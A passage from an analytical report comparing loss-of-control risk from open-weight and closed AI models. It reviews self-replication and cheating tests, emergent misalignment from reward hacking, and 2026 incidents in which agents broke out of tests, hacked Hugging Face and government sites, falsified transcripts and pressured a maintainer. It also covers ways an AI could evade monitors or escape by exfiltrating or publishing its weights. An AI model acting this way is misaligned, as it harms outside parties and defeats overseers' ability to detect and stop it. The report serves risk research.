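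R could matter even if it were tiny. If people ran ten million agents a year and one in a million went rogue, ten agents a year would go rogue and look for computers to run on. A test with a few hundred trials would almost certainly miss a rate that low. Researchers therefore study milder behaviour that they can observe more often, such as an agent making more copies of itself than a job needs or breaking rules to finish it. It is hard to judge how much this behaviour reveals about the rarer, more serious kind.

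### Copying under workplace pressure

The most direct test comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of an online service, with instructions that never mentioned copying. They tested 15 open models and six closed ones, counting a model tested with reasoning on and off as two. Each agent worked on a cluster, a group of machines whose management software can start another copy of a program with a single command. Each model had ten trials in each of two situations.

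In the first situation, the service was overloaded and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. The usual fix is to start more copies, and three were enough. Zhang and colleagues recorded "overuse" when an agent went beyond what the job required.

In the second, the agent was instructed to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down its copies to save resources. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate installation of itself that the process would not remove.

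| Model | Type | Overuse under heavy load | Overuse under threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Open | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Open | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 40% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 10% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 60% | 30% |
| Average of all 15 open models | | 41% | 19% |
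| Average of all 6 closed models | | 17% | 63% |

Open models looked more reckless than closed ones in the first test and less reckless in the second. Ten trials is a small number, but chance can't explain Claude Sonnet 4 going from none out of ten to nine out of ten.

Lack of ability explains part of the reversal, because some of the weaker open models never managed to start a copy in the second situation and so could not start too many. But Qwen-2.5-72B started copies there in eight of its ten trials, with no recorded overuse. A model's tendency to overdo things seems to depend heavily on the situation, so one test score can't stand in for R.

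Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that more than half of the agents show "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". The agents were assigned to keep the service running, copying was a normal way to do that, and the copies stayed on a cluster where the operator could delete them. Some of the errors were mundane, such as a small Qwen model expanding the wrong service because it took the first name on an alphabetical list. Making more copies than the job needs wastes resources, but it is not an attempt to escape.

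In a more revealing variation on the first test, the researchers added a rule against consuming any of the cluster's resources. This conflicted with the job, since the usual fix for an overload is to use more resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini went from copying itself in nine trials to two. The open model Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning off, still copied itself in nine trials out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly. So one open model and one closed model broke an explicit rule in almost every trial to do the job.

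When the researchers also warned that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that self-preservation can override rules, but a difference of one trial is no evidence of that. Their finding that reasoning makes models more restrained is also weakly supported. Under heavy load, switching reasoning on lowered overuse by only two trials in ten for each of the two Qwen3 models, and their tables are inconsistent about which setting of Qwen3-32B did worse in the second situation.

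The closed agents copied only their software and settings, so the models' developers could have cut off every copy. The open agents also copied the weights, which left only the operator or the cluster's host able to stop them. Zhang and colleagues add that hobbyists and small teams often give agents direct control of a cluster without the approval steps a large company would have. They mention a misconfigured agent that added copies on a user's cluster without limit.

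### No spontaneous replication, but a great deal of cheating

As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, even though their scores on replication tasks had risen steeply since 2023. This shows that the ability can grow a lot without the behaviour appearing. But those tasks tell the model to carry out steps of replication, so they are poorly suited to detecting whether a model would start unasked.

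The UK AI Security Institute looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. It ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning openly about doing this. Even if the monitor missed nothing, finding no cases in 2,700 transcripts rules out only rates above about one in 900. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

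A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, went further and said that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By July 2026, the Institute's own results no longer supported so broad a statement, because every model it examined had tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests, with no clear trend from weaker to stronger models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute examined five models and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

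In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally set up a test that was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off AISI's security alarms and caused no damage. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August) describes closed-model agents taking other unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation.

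None of these models copied itself, but the cases show how a model could copy itself to another machine without being told to, even if it had no drive to survive. A model that will run unauthorised code on someone else's machine to finish a task might also run a copy of itself there if that would help. Whether it would do so in practice is unknown.

This kind of cheating is common. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding agents hard problems in an environment from which the answers had been carefully removed. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. The agents searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database underneath that history, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code. Gui attributes this habit to training in environments where such searches often worked.

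Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the apparent successes. The harshest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under these warnings, some models switched from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more than they did without a warning. The operator writes such instructions, so a careless operator will tend to see more cheating whether the model is open or closed. With a closed model, though, the developer can add its own instructions and checks.

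### How open models score against closed ones

The best current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. It lists "reward hacking" under loss of control and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

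Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 16.6% to 44.1% for the four open models. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had far lower rates, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models had even higher rates (50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash).

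Openness probably doesn't explain these scores. Google's closed models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider range than that of all the open models. How each developer trained its model seems to matter much more than whether it published the weights. The best open model also scored close to Claude Opus 5, a closed model from earlier in the year, at 14.1%. If developers are learning how to train this behaviour away, open models may improve after a delay, as they have in ability. That is a guess from a single set of imprecise scores. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

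Someone choosing between the best available models still faces a real gap. An agent running on the best-scoring open model was about 20 times as likely to cheat as one running on GPT-6.2 Astra. That doesn't mean it is 20 times as likely to go rogue. Deleting another team's file and setting up a hidden copy of itself would both involve overstepping a limit to finish a job, but nobody has measured how closely the two behaviors are correlated.

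A broader survey, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found instead that open and closed models have similar levels of safety overall, with open models notably worse only on biological risks. The two findings are compatible because the survey covers the whole range of models, including weak closed ones, whereas the large gap in Gray Swan's results is between open models and those of the two leading closed developers.

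Open models get much less of this testing than closed ones. Leading developers of closed models publish long safety reports with each release. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which a cloud company commissioned, says that dedicated safety studies of open models barely exist. The few that exist mostly concern misuse. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has sections on general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on what the model does unprompted. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes SaferAI's evaluation of the same model, which is about its guardrails. There seems to be no public comparison of whether current open and closed models resist shutdown.

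Tse and colleagues found "no substantial evidence" that open release worsens loss of control. Another reason to treat this finding with caution is that few people have looked for such evidence, and those who have mostly tested models as their developers published them.

### How further training changes a model's behaviour

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken an open model's safety training, because the model's caution and its other skills depend on the same weights. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts those weights to improve one task, with no check on how the model's other behavior changes. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer can't assume its safety training will still work after other people fine-tune the model.

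Developers can't easily prevent this by filtering the original training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works less well on simple tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, than on knowledge of a whole field of science.

A model that has lost its refusals is more willing to follow harmful instructions, which is mainly a misuse problem, but it is not necessarily more likely to go rogue. The loss matters even without a harmful instruction when an agent doing an ordinary job comes up with a plan that includes a step it would once have refused, such as logging in to a machine with someone else's password.

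Training can also make a model worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It appeared in both closed and open models. When the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the effect went away. This suggests that the models had learned something general about what sort of assistant writes insecure code without saying so, as well as how to write it.

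Few people would train a model on secretly insecure code by accident. Learning to cheat is a more realistic route to misbehavior, and it can happen whenever training rewards a model for passing a test that has loopholes. Researchers at Anthropic reported that models that discovered such loopholes while training on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of the effect outside the company, using training methods that anyone can inspect.

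Another attempt, reported in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, produced cheating but no gross misalignment of other kinds. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Both learned to cheat and also cheated on new tasks with a different structure. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. One reader commented on the paper that several earlier attempts to produce wider misalignment had also failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make emergent misalignment look more common than it is. The same reader suggested that safety training during Kimi K2.5's development might have protected it from wider misalignment.

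The narrower effect therefore has firmer support, since training that rewards cheating reliably produces models that cheat elsewhere but only sometimes produces models with worse tendencies. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that again found these worse tendencies, so the disagreement is not over. It is still unclear which conditions lead to each result, so people who fine-tune an open model on coding tasks at home can't tell which to expect.

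Developers of closed models run the same risk when they train them, probably on a larger scale. But a large developer can test a model for unwanted behaviour before release, while someone who shares a fine-tuned open model may test only whether it does the new task well.

### Many versions of one model

Anyone can alter an open model, and thousands of people do. Some argue that tests of the original are therefore nearly irrelevant, because the risk depends on the worst version in circulation.

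Suppose an open model has 10,000 altered versions, each running 100 agents. In 9,990 versions, an agent's chance of going rogue unprompted is one in ten million. In the other ten, fine-tuning has raised it to one in a hundred. The ordinary versions would produce an expected 0.1 rogue agents, and the ten bad ones would produce 10. One version in a thousand would account for 99% of the risk. An evaluator who tested 100 versions at random would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten.

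A closed model has fewer versions, and its developer can examine them, including those customers fine-tune through its service. Given these figures, testing a typical version would reassure us about the closed model but badly mislead us about the open one.

The reply is that the worst versions are usually little used, weak or deliberately made. The table below changes the example accordingly.

| Assumption about the ten bad versions | Expected rogue agents from ordinary versions | Expected rogue agents from bad versions |
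|---|---|---|
| Each runs 100 agents | 0.1 | 10 |
| Each runs one agent | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each runs one agent, and only one of the ten became dangerous by accident | 0.1 | 0.01 by accident, 0.09 by design |

If hardly anyone runs the bad versions, they add no more risk than the ordinary ones. Careless fine-tuning also tends to damage a model's skills, and the people who do it mostly work with small models they can afford to run. Agents running on these models would be less likely to find a host and stay on it, which would lower H and P as well.

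Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Most of these models are meant for users who don't want refusals, and have no particular tendency to act on their own. If somebody trains a model to spread and then releases it, that is an attack that needs no further direction, and a good misuse assessment should already include it.

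The worst-version argument is stronger for misuse than for unprompted behaviour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". That is roughly right for misuse, because an attacker will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. But ordinary users have no reason to seek out a version that is prone to leaving their control, so they would come across one only by chance.

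The reply is weakest when a popular version is dangerous and nobody has noticed. Users choose a fine-tuned model because it does its job well, and a coding model that learned to cheat might look unusually good at coding. Casper and colleagues also warn that open models often pass between several people, any of whom could add a behaviour hidden from later users. In the example, a single bad version running 100,000 agents would produce an expected 1,000 rogue agents, far more than all the other versions combined.

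A bad version could also become common without users choosing it, if its agents copied themselves faster than people removed them. That would require replication skill and hardware that small models mostly still lack. An evaluator with limited time would therefore learn most from testing capable, widely downloaded versions in several situations to see how they behave when a job becomes difficult.

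## How closed frontier systems compare

The best-documented cases of AI agents breaking into other people's systems unprompted involved closed models. Most of these cases date from 2026, and several happened while a company was testing models with their usual safeguards switched off. These cases support the view that systems inside AI companies are the larger source of loss-of-control risk. But people know about them largely because closed developers keep records and publish some of what they find, and nobody does the same for open models.

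### Why closed systems could be the larger source

Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in closed models, since open models trail even the publicly available closed models by months. Companies also run their own models in large numbers to write code, do research and test new systems.

An agent inside an AI company starts with most of what a rogue agent elsewhere would have to find, because the chips, serving software and weights are already there. Wiblin (2026) explains that such agents often inherit the permissions of the employee they work for, including permission to start jobs on the company's cloud machines. So H, the damage formula's term for the chance of finding somewhere to run, is high from the start.

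An agent running inside an AI company also has closer access to the company's defences. AI companies mostly monitor their agents with their own models, so the monitor may have the same flaws as the agent. An agent that can read the company's research code might learn how the monitoring works.

Outsiders see little of this. Wiblin notes that transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union apply to models only once companies sell them to the public. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

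### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to these models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the models plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and remove them. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

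According to Wiblin, "small" here means roughly enough computing power to run one copy of a frontier model. The most likely motive was simply to finish a task. Companies usually give agents limited computing power and train them to complete their tasks, so an agent may take more than its share.

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a hostile model could do this. He found many gaps in the monitoring but estimated that a rogue agent trying to achieve anything significant would be caught within days, or weeks at most. The models made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell 16 good strategies for evading the company's monitoring from 16 bad ones. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing in four attempts, so it could not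 pay for its own hardware outside the company.

The companies had some influence over what METR published, since they could remove private information and could leave the project without an announcement. METR also says its need for good working relationships with them affected how it designed the project and which removals it objected to. These pressures would tend to make the companies look safer, so they give little reason to doubt the finding that all four were vulnerable. But METR judged what the agents could plausibly do, and did not report that a rogue deployment of this kind had become established anywhere.

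### The Hugging Face incident

Four months after METR's assessment period, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in an isolated environment with reduced safeguards, and some of their tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another, got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had neither asked for this nor noticed it. The main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

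METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many already had a valid answer but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI says the attack gained them nothing.

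OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 4% of them took part. That is still far higher than one in a million, a rate that would already matter across millions of deployments. But it can't be used as an estimate of R, the chance that an ordinary deployment goes rogue, because OpenAI had set very hard tasks, removed safeguards and trained the main model to be unusually persistent. The agents also didn't act independently. One agent started the main message board, and hundreds of others followed its lead or responded to agents that had.

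The timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the tests, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and begin repairs |
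| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents are back on the internet within about a day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and starts to contain them |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down the model family and locked away its weights |
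| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role nine days after the first break-in and eight weeks after agents first got onto the internet without permission.

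Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents because the models directing them ran on its machines. The agents had also left programs running on Hugging Face's servers, and shutting everything down was slower than closing an account. On 19 July, after an earlier test had ended, agents running on a different internal model had found material left behind by that test's agents and used it to regain administrator access.

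Whether this was loss of control depends on how one treats the days when nobody knew about the attack. OpenAI had the power to end it throughout, but couldn't use that power until it noticed the agents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. The incident seems best described as a temporary loss of control that ended when OpenAI noticed it.

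Some experts thought the reaction was overblown. A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* blamed the people who relaxed the controls and rewarded success, and saw no evidence that the AI had independently chosen to escape. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

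OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't cast much doubt on the event, since Hugging Face reported the break-in first and METR read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. The argument about intent is stronger, because the agents were trying to pass a test and nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted to survive or run somewhere else. But an agent could leave unprompted without wanting either. METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

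METR's evidence has limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could remove private information from the published account, although METR says the account acknowledges any important removals. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Such transcripts could therefore mislead a developer that relies on them to supervise its agents.

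The incident is also a warning about open models. OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have flagged the attack, but it was off during the tests. Someone who downloads an open model has no such monitoring unless they set it up themselves. OpenAI also expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. It competes with their developers, so it has a reason to stress this, but the forecast is credible because open models have only a short lag in hacking ability.

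### Other incidents in 2026

In July, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the models acted against real people and organisations, including by trying to trick people into adding malware to a free software project. AISI's later account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), describes Mythos 5 creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

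AISI announced the incident, which was public by August. AISI was running the agents, so it could end the test itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI could also have withdrawn access to their models. An outside tester running an open model on its own machines would have had only the ability to end the test itself.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests, which it could do because it controlled the agents. But it had been slow to notice the problem. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to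 a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and later complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

CultureAI's *The rise of rogue AI agents* reports that Irregular, a company testing a model for Meta, accidentally gave the model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness in an outside service. Meta learned of the incident from Irregular afterwards, too late to stop it.

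*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes further OpenAI cases, disclosed in late September, that involved US government sites. An OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

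In all of these cases the developer or tester still controlled the model and could withdraw it or end the test. Delays in noticing and reporting the behaviour were a bigger weakness, and ran to months in several cases. The ability to shut down a closed model is therefore less valuable than it appears, because it limits how long an incident can last once people know about it but does little to limit what happens before then.

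### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

Newspapers have described most of these events as AI "escaping" or "going rogue". Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four kinds of behaviour that these phrases lump together. Breaking in means gaining access to someone else's system without permission, as human hackers do. Breaking out means getting past the barriers meant to contain the agent. In a full escape, the AI would run where its developer couldn't reach it. The fourth kind, insider infiltration, resembles the rogue deployments METR studied.

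Sourbut thought in October 2026 that breaking in and breaking out had both happened, but that full escape and insider infiltration had not. The Hugging Face agents broke out and broke in. The model in Meta's incident broke in but did not need to break out, because Irregular had connected it to the internet by mistake. The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved neither, since anyone can send a tip through a public form.

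In the recorded cases, closed-model agents have therefore repeatedly taken the early steps but never the last one, which is also by far the hardest for them.

### What protects closed weights

An agent running on a closed model has to get the weights out of the company to escape fully and keep running on the same model. The table compares its situation with that of an agent whose model is already public.

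| What the agent needs | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Get past the developer's protections | Download them, or copy them from its own machine |
| A way to move them | Send a very large file out without anyone noticing | Use an ordinary public download |
| Hardware | Probably many data-centre chips | Anything from one chip to many, depending on the model |
| To avoid suspicion | Hide a model that nobody outside the company should have | Look like one of many lawful users of the same model |

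The last row matters once the agent has escaped. A cloud company that found a stolen frontier model on a customer's machine would know something was wrong, but it would have no reason to look further if it found a popular open model.

The size of closed models also helps protect their weights. Companies can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so copying a whole model takes a long time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face downloaded one private file of 731 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would be nearly 1,400 times larger.

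Access rules are another barrier, but they differ between companies, so closed systems are not all equally protected. Wiblin reports that in May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to model weights, so an agent using one employee's permissions would also have to persuade or deceive a second person. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had none, as far as outsiders knew.

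The July incident tested some of these defences. Agents gained full administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and reached some of the company's cloud credentials. This showed that OpenAI's internal barriers were weaker than its staff believed, though not that the agents could have read the weights. OpenAI responded partly by tightening access to weights.

People can also steal or leak a closed model's weights. The 2023 LLaMA leak is weak evidence about theft from a well-guarded company, because Meta had already sent the files to outside researchers, and frontier developers today do not share their weights this way. No theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so these developers have probably kept their weights secure so far, although outsiders would not necessarily know if they had not.

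An agent might not need private hardware. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke imagines a model that publishes its own weights on the internet and becomes useful enough that people willingly run it. If that happened, the worst failure at a closed developer would be an accidental open release of a frontier model. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with the same tendencies gives up containment voluntarily, although it can test the model first and decide not to publish.

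An agent running on a closed model could also get around the barrier by leaving behind a successor that runs on an open-weight model, so open weights could make some incidents at closed developers harder to end.

### Why counting incidents misleads

By the end of 2026 there were dozens of published incidents with closed models and hardly any unprompted ones with open models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR's risk report alone documented dozens across the major AI companies. The two kinds of incident have very different chances of becoming public, so these counts are not strong evidence that the danger comes from closed systems.

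Developers of closed models record what their agents do and employ people to read the records, and some publish what they find. When an open-model agent misbehaves on someone's home computer or rented server, no developer sees it, and the operator may not notice or may choose not to report it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) points to the same gap in oversight.

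If each open-model incident had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 incidents had. At a 50% chance, ten incidents would almost certainly have produced at least one report. The lack of reports is therefore informative only if people are looking for incidents. It is stronger evidence against large incidents than small ones, since the victim of a serious break-in would probably notice it whatever model the attacker used.

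The record of closed-model incidents is also incomplete. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the July attack. Companies also choose what to publish about incidents that no outsider detects. The true number of closed-model incidents must be higher than the published number, but nobody knows whether it exceeds the number of open-model incidents.

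METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones for deeper investigation. That would improve the record for closed models, but it could also make them look worse than open-weight models, because no single company could keep such a log for a model that thousands of unaffiliated people run.

Victims and outside researchers can fill part of the gap, though they may not be able to tell what model an agent runs on. *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers found failed attempts by AI agents to hack government websites. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, which helped identify the source, but an agent on a hijacked machine might not leave such evidence.

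### Documented cases with open models

In the most prominent report involving open technology, a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to what Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, calls "a swarm of open-source agents". Furze doesn't regard it as a case of rogue AI. The attack was purely misuse if people sent the agents to steal the records and could still call them off, but it was also loss of control if they no longer could.

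The term "open-source agents" is also ambiguous, because an open-source harness such as OpenClaw can run on a closed model. The case counts against open weights only if the model itself was open.

A similar attack exposed more than 300,000 identity records held by a North African government authority. Whitehead (2026), in *ISS*, reports that the attackers used AI agents to break in. This is also misuse, whether the model was open-weight or closed, unless the agents escaped the attackers' control.

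The clearest unprompted case linked to a developer of open models is the cryptocurrency-mining agent from Alibaba-linked scientists, which also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba cloud machine to an outside computer. But this happened while the researchers were still developing the agent, and they discovered it through their own security alerts. The case is more like the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic than anything a downloaded model has done.

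Before its developer publishes the weights, an open-weight model can misbehave inside the company just as a closed model can, with access to its own weights and the company's chips. Publishing the weights later does not reduce that earlier risk, so developers of open models need the same internal security as developers of closed models.

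## What defenders lose and gain when weights are open

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer deal with a rogue agent running on the model by monitoring how people use it, correcting a fault in every copy, cutting off an account or withdrawing the model. Other companies can do some of this, but none can do it everywhere. Defenders gain the ability to run, inspect and alter the same weights.

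### Who could replace the developer

| What the developer loses | Who could partly replace it | Where nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Watching use | Companies that rent out the model, and operators who keep logs | Private or hijacked machines without logs |
| Correcting a fault everywhere | Companies that rent out the model, for their own customers | Copies that nobody updates |
| Cutting off an account | Cloud companies, payment firms, internet providers, device makers | A willing owner's hardware, unless someone cuts its power or connection |
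| Withdrawing the model | Model-sharing sites, for new downloads | Copies people already have |

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can scan requests much as a closed developer does. A cloud company that rents out bare machines normally sees much less, mainly who pays, how hard the processors are working and how much data goes in and out. An internet provider sees only the traffic, which is usually encrypted. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of AI training spread across many sites, but concedes that a competent opponent might disguise them. A rogue agent would be harder to spot this way, because once it has its model it may send little more than ordinary web traffic.

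Defenders also have indirect signals. Tse and colleagues suggest that abuse of comparable closed models can hint at what people do with downloaded ones, and that researchers can monitor the altered versions people share publicly. These methods reveal patterns of misuse but would not find a particular agent on a particular machine.

The operator is better placed to do that. A developer could publish monitoring software along with the weights, and a careless operator might well leave it running, although a criminal would switch it off. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about optional safety filters, which are trivial to remove but still help prevent accidents. Such software should therefore help more with surrendered control and unprompted departures than with deliberate attacks.

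Fixes to an open model reach its users unevenly. A company that rents out the model can move all its customers to a repaired version at once, while people who run their own copies have to install it themselves. The operators of a model-sharing site can warn people who have built on a faulty model only if they know which versions descend from it. Casper and colleagues describe methods that can identify these descendants from the weights alone, but only among versions that people have uploaded. A rogue agent has no operator to install the repair, and it has no reason to install one that makes it easier to stop.

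Whoever controls the agent's hardware, money or connection could cut it off. The maker of a television box could issue an update that closes the interface attackers use, but makers of cheap unbranded boxes may never do so. Barnett wants new AI chips to contain a tamper-resistant mechanism that stops them from working unless their location can be verified. The authorities would then know where to look for hardware able to run a large model, but not what was running on it. The mechanism would also not cover household devices or chips people already own.

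Withdrawal depends mainly on the sharing sites, which leave many altered models up. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Stephen Casper, the lead author of that paper on open-weight safeguards, told the audience to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated". The search turned up some 7,000 models that people had altered to remove their safeguards. A site could find and delete these by searching for the same words, but uploaders could then choose other names. Casper and colleagues report that sharing sites already struggle to find the models that break their rules. Tse and colleagues add that limits on how people may use a model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

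Some designs would let people run a model themselves while the developer kept an off switch. The developer could keep a few layers on its own server, tie the model to approved hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. According to Casper and colleagues, withholding layers is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct them. They also report that the encryption methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, which is thousands of times too small. A model released in any of these ways would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

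How much the loss of these controls matters depends on what only a developer can do, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives some idea of that. On 16 July the company announced that it had closed the hole the agents came through, removed their foothold and replaced the stolen credentials, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack. So a victim can clear its systems without the developer's help, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source and prevent them from trying somewhere else. No single company could have done that if the agents had run on open models on scattered machines.

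### Whether stronger models can contain weaker ones

Even if nobody can shut off uncontrolled agents at their source, defenders might still contain them with better models. A researcher who develops safety techniques for AI companies argued this in a reply to *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an early 2025 essay. In the researcher's view, powerful models that stay under their developers' control would block attacks by uncontrolled models and compete with them in research and for resources.

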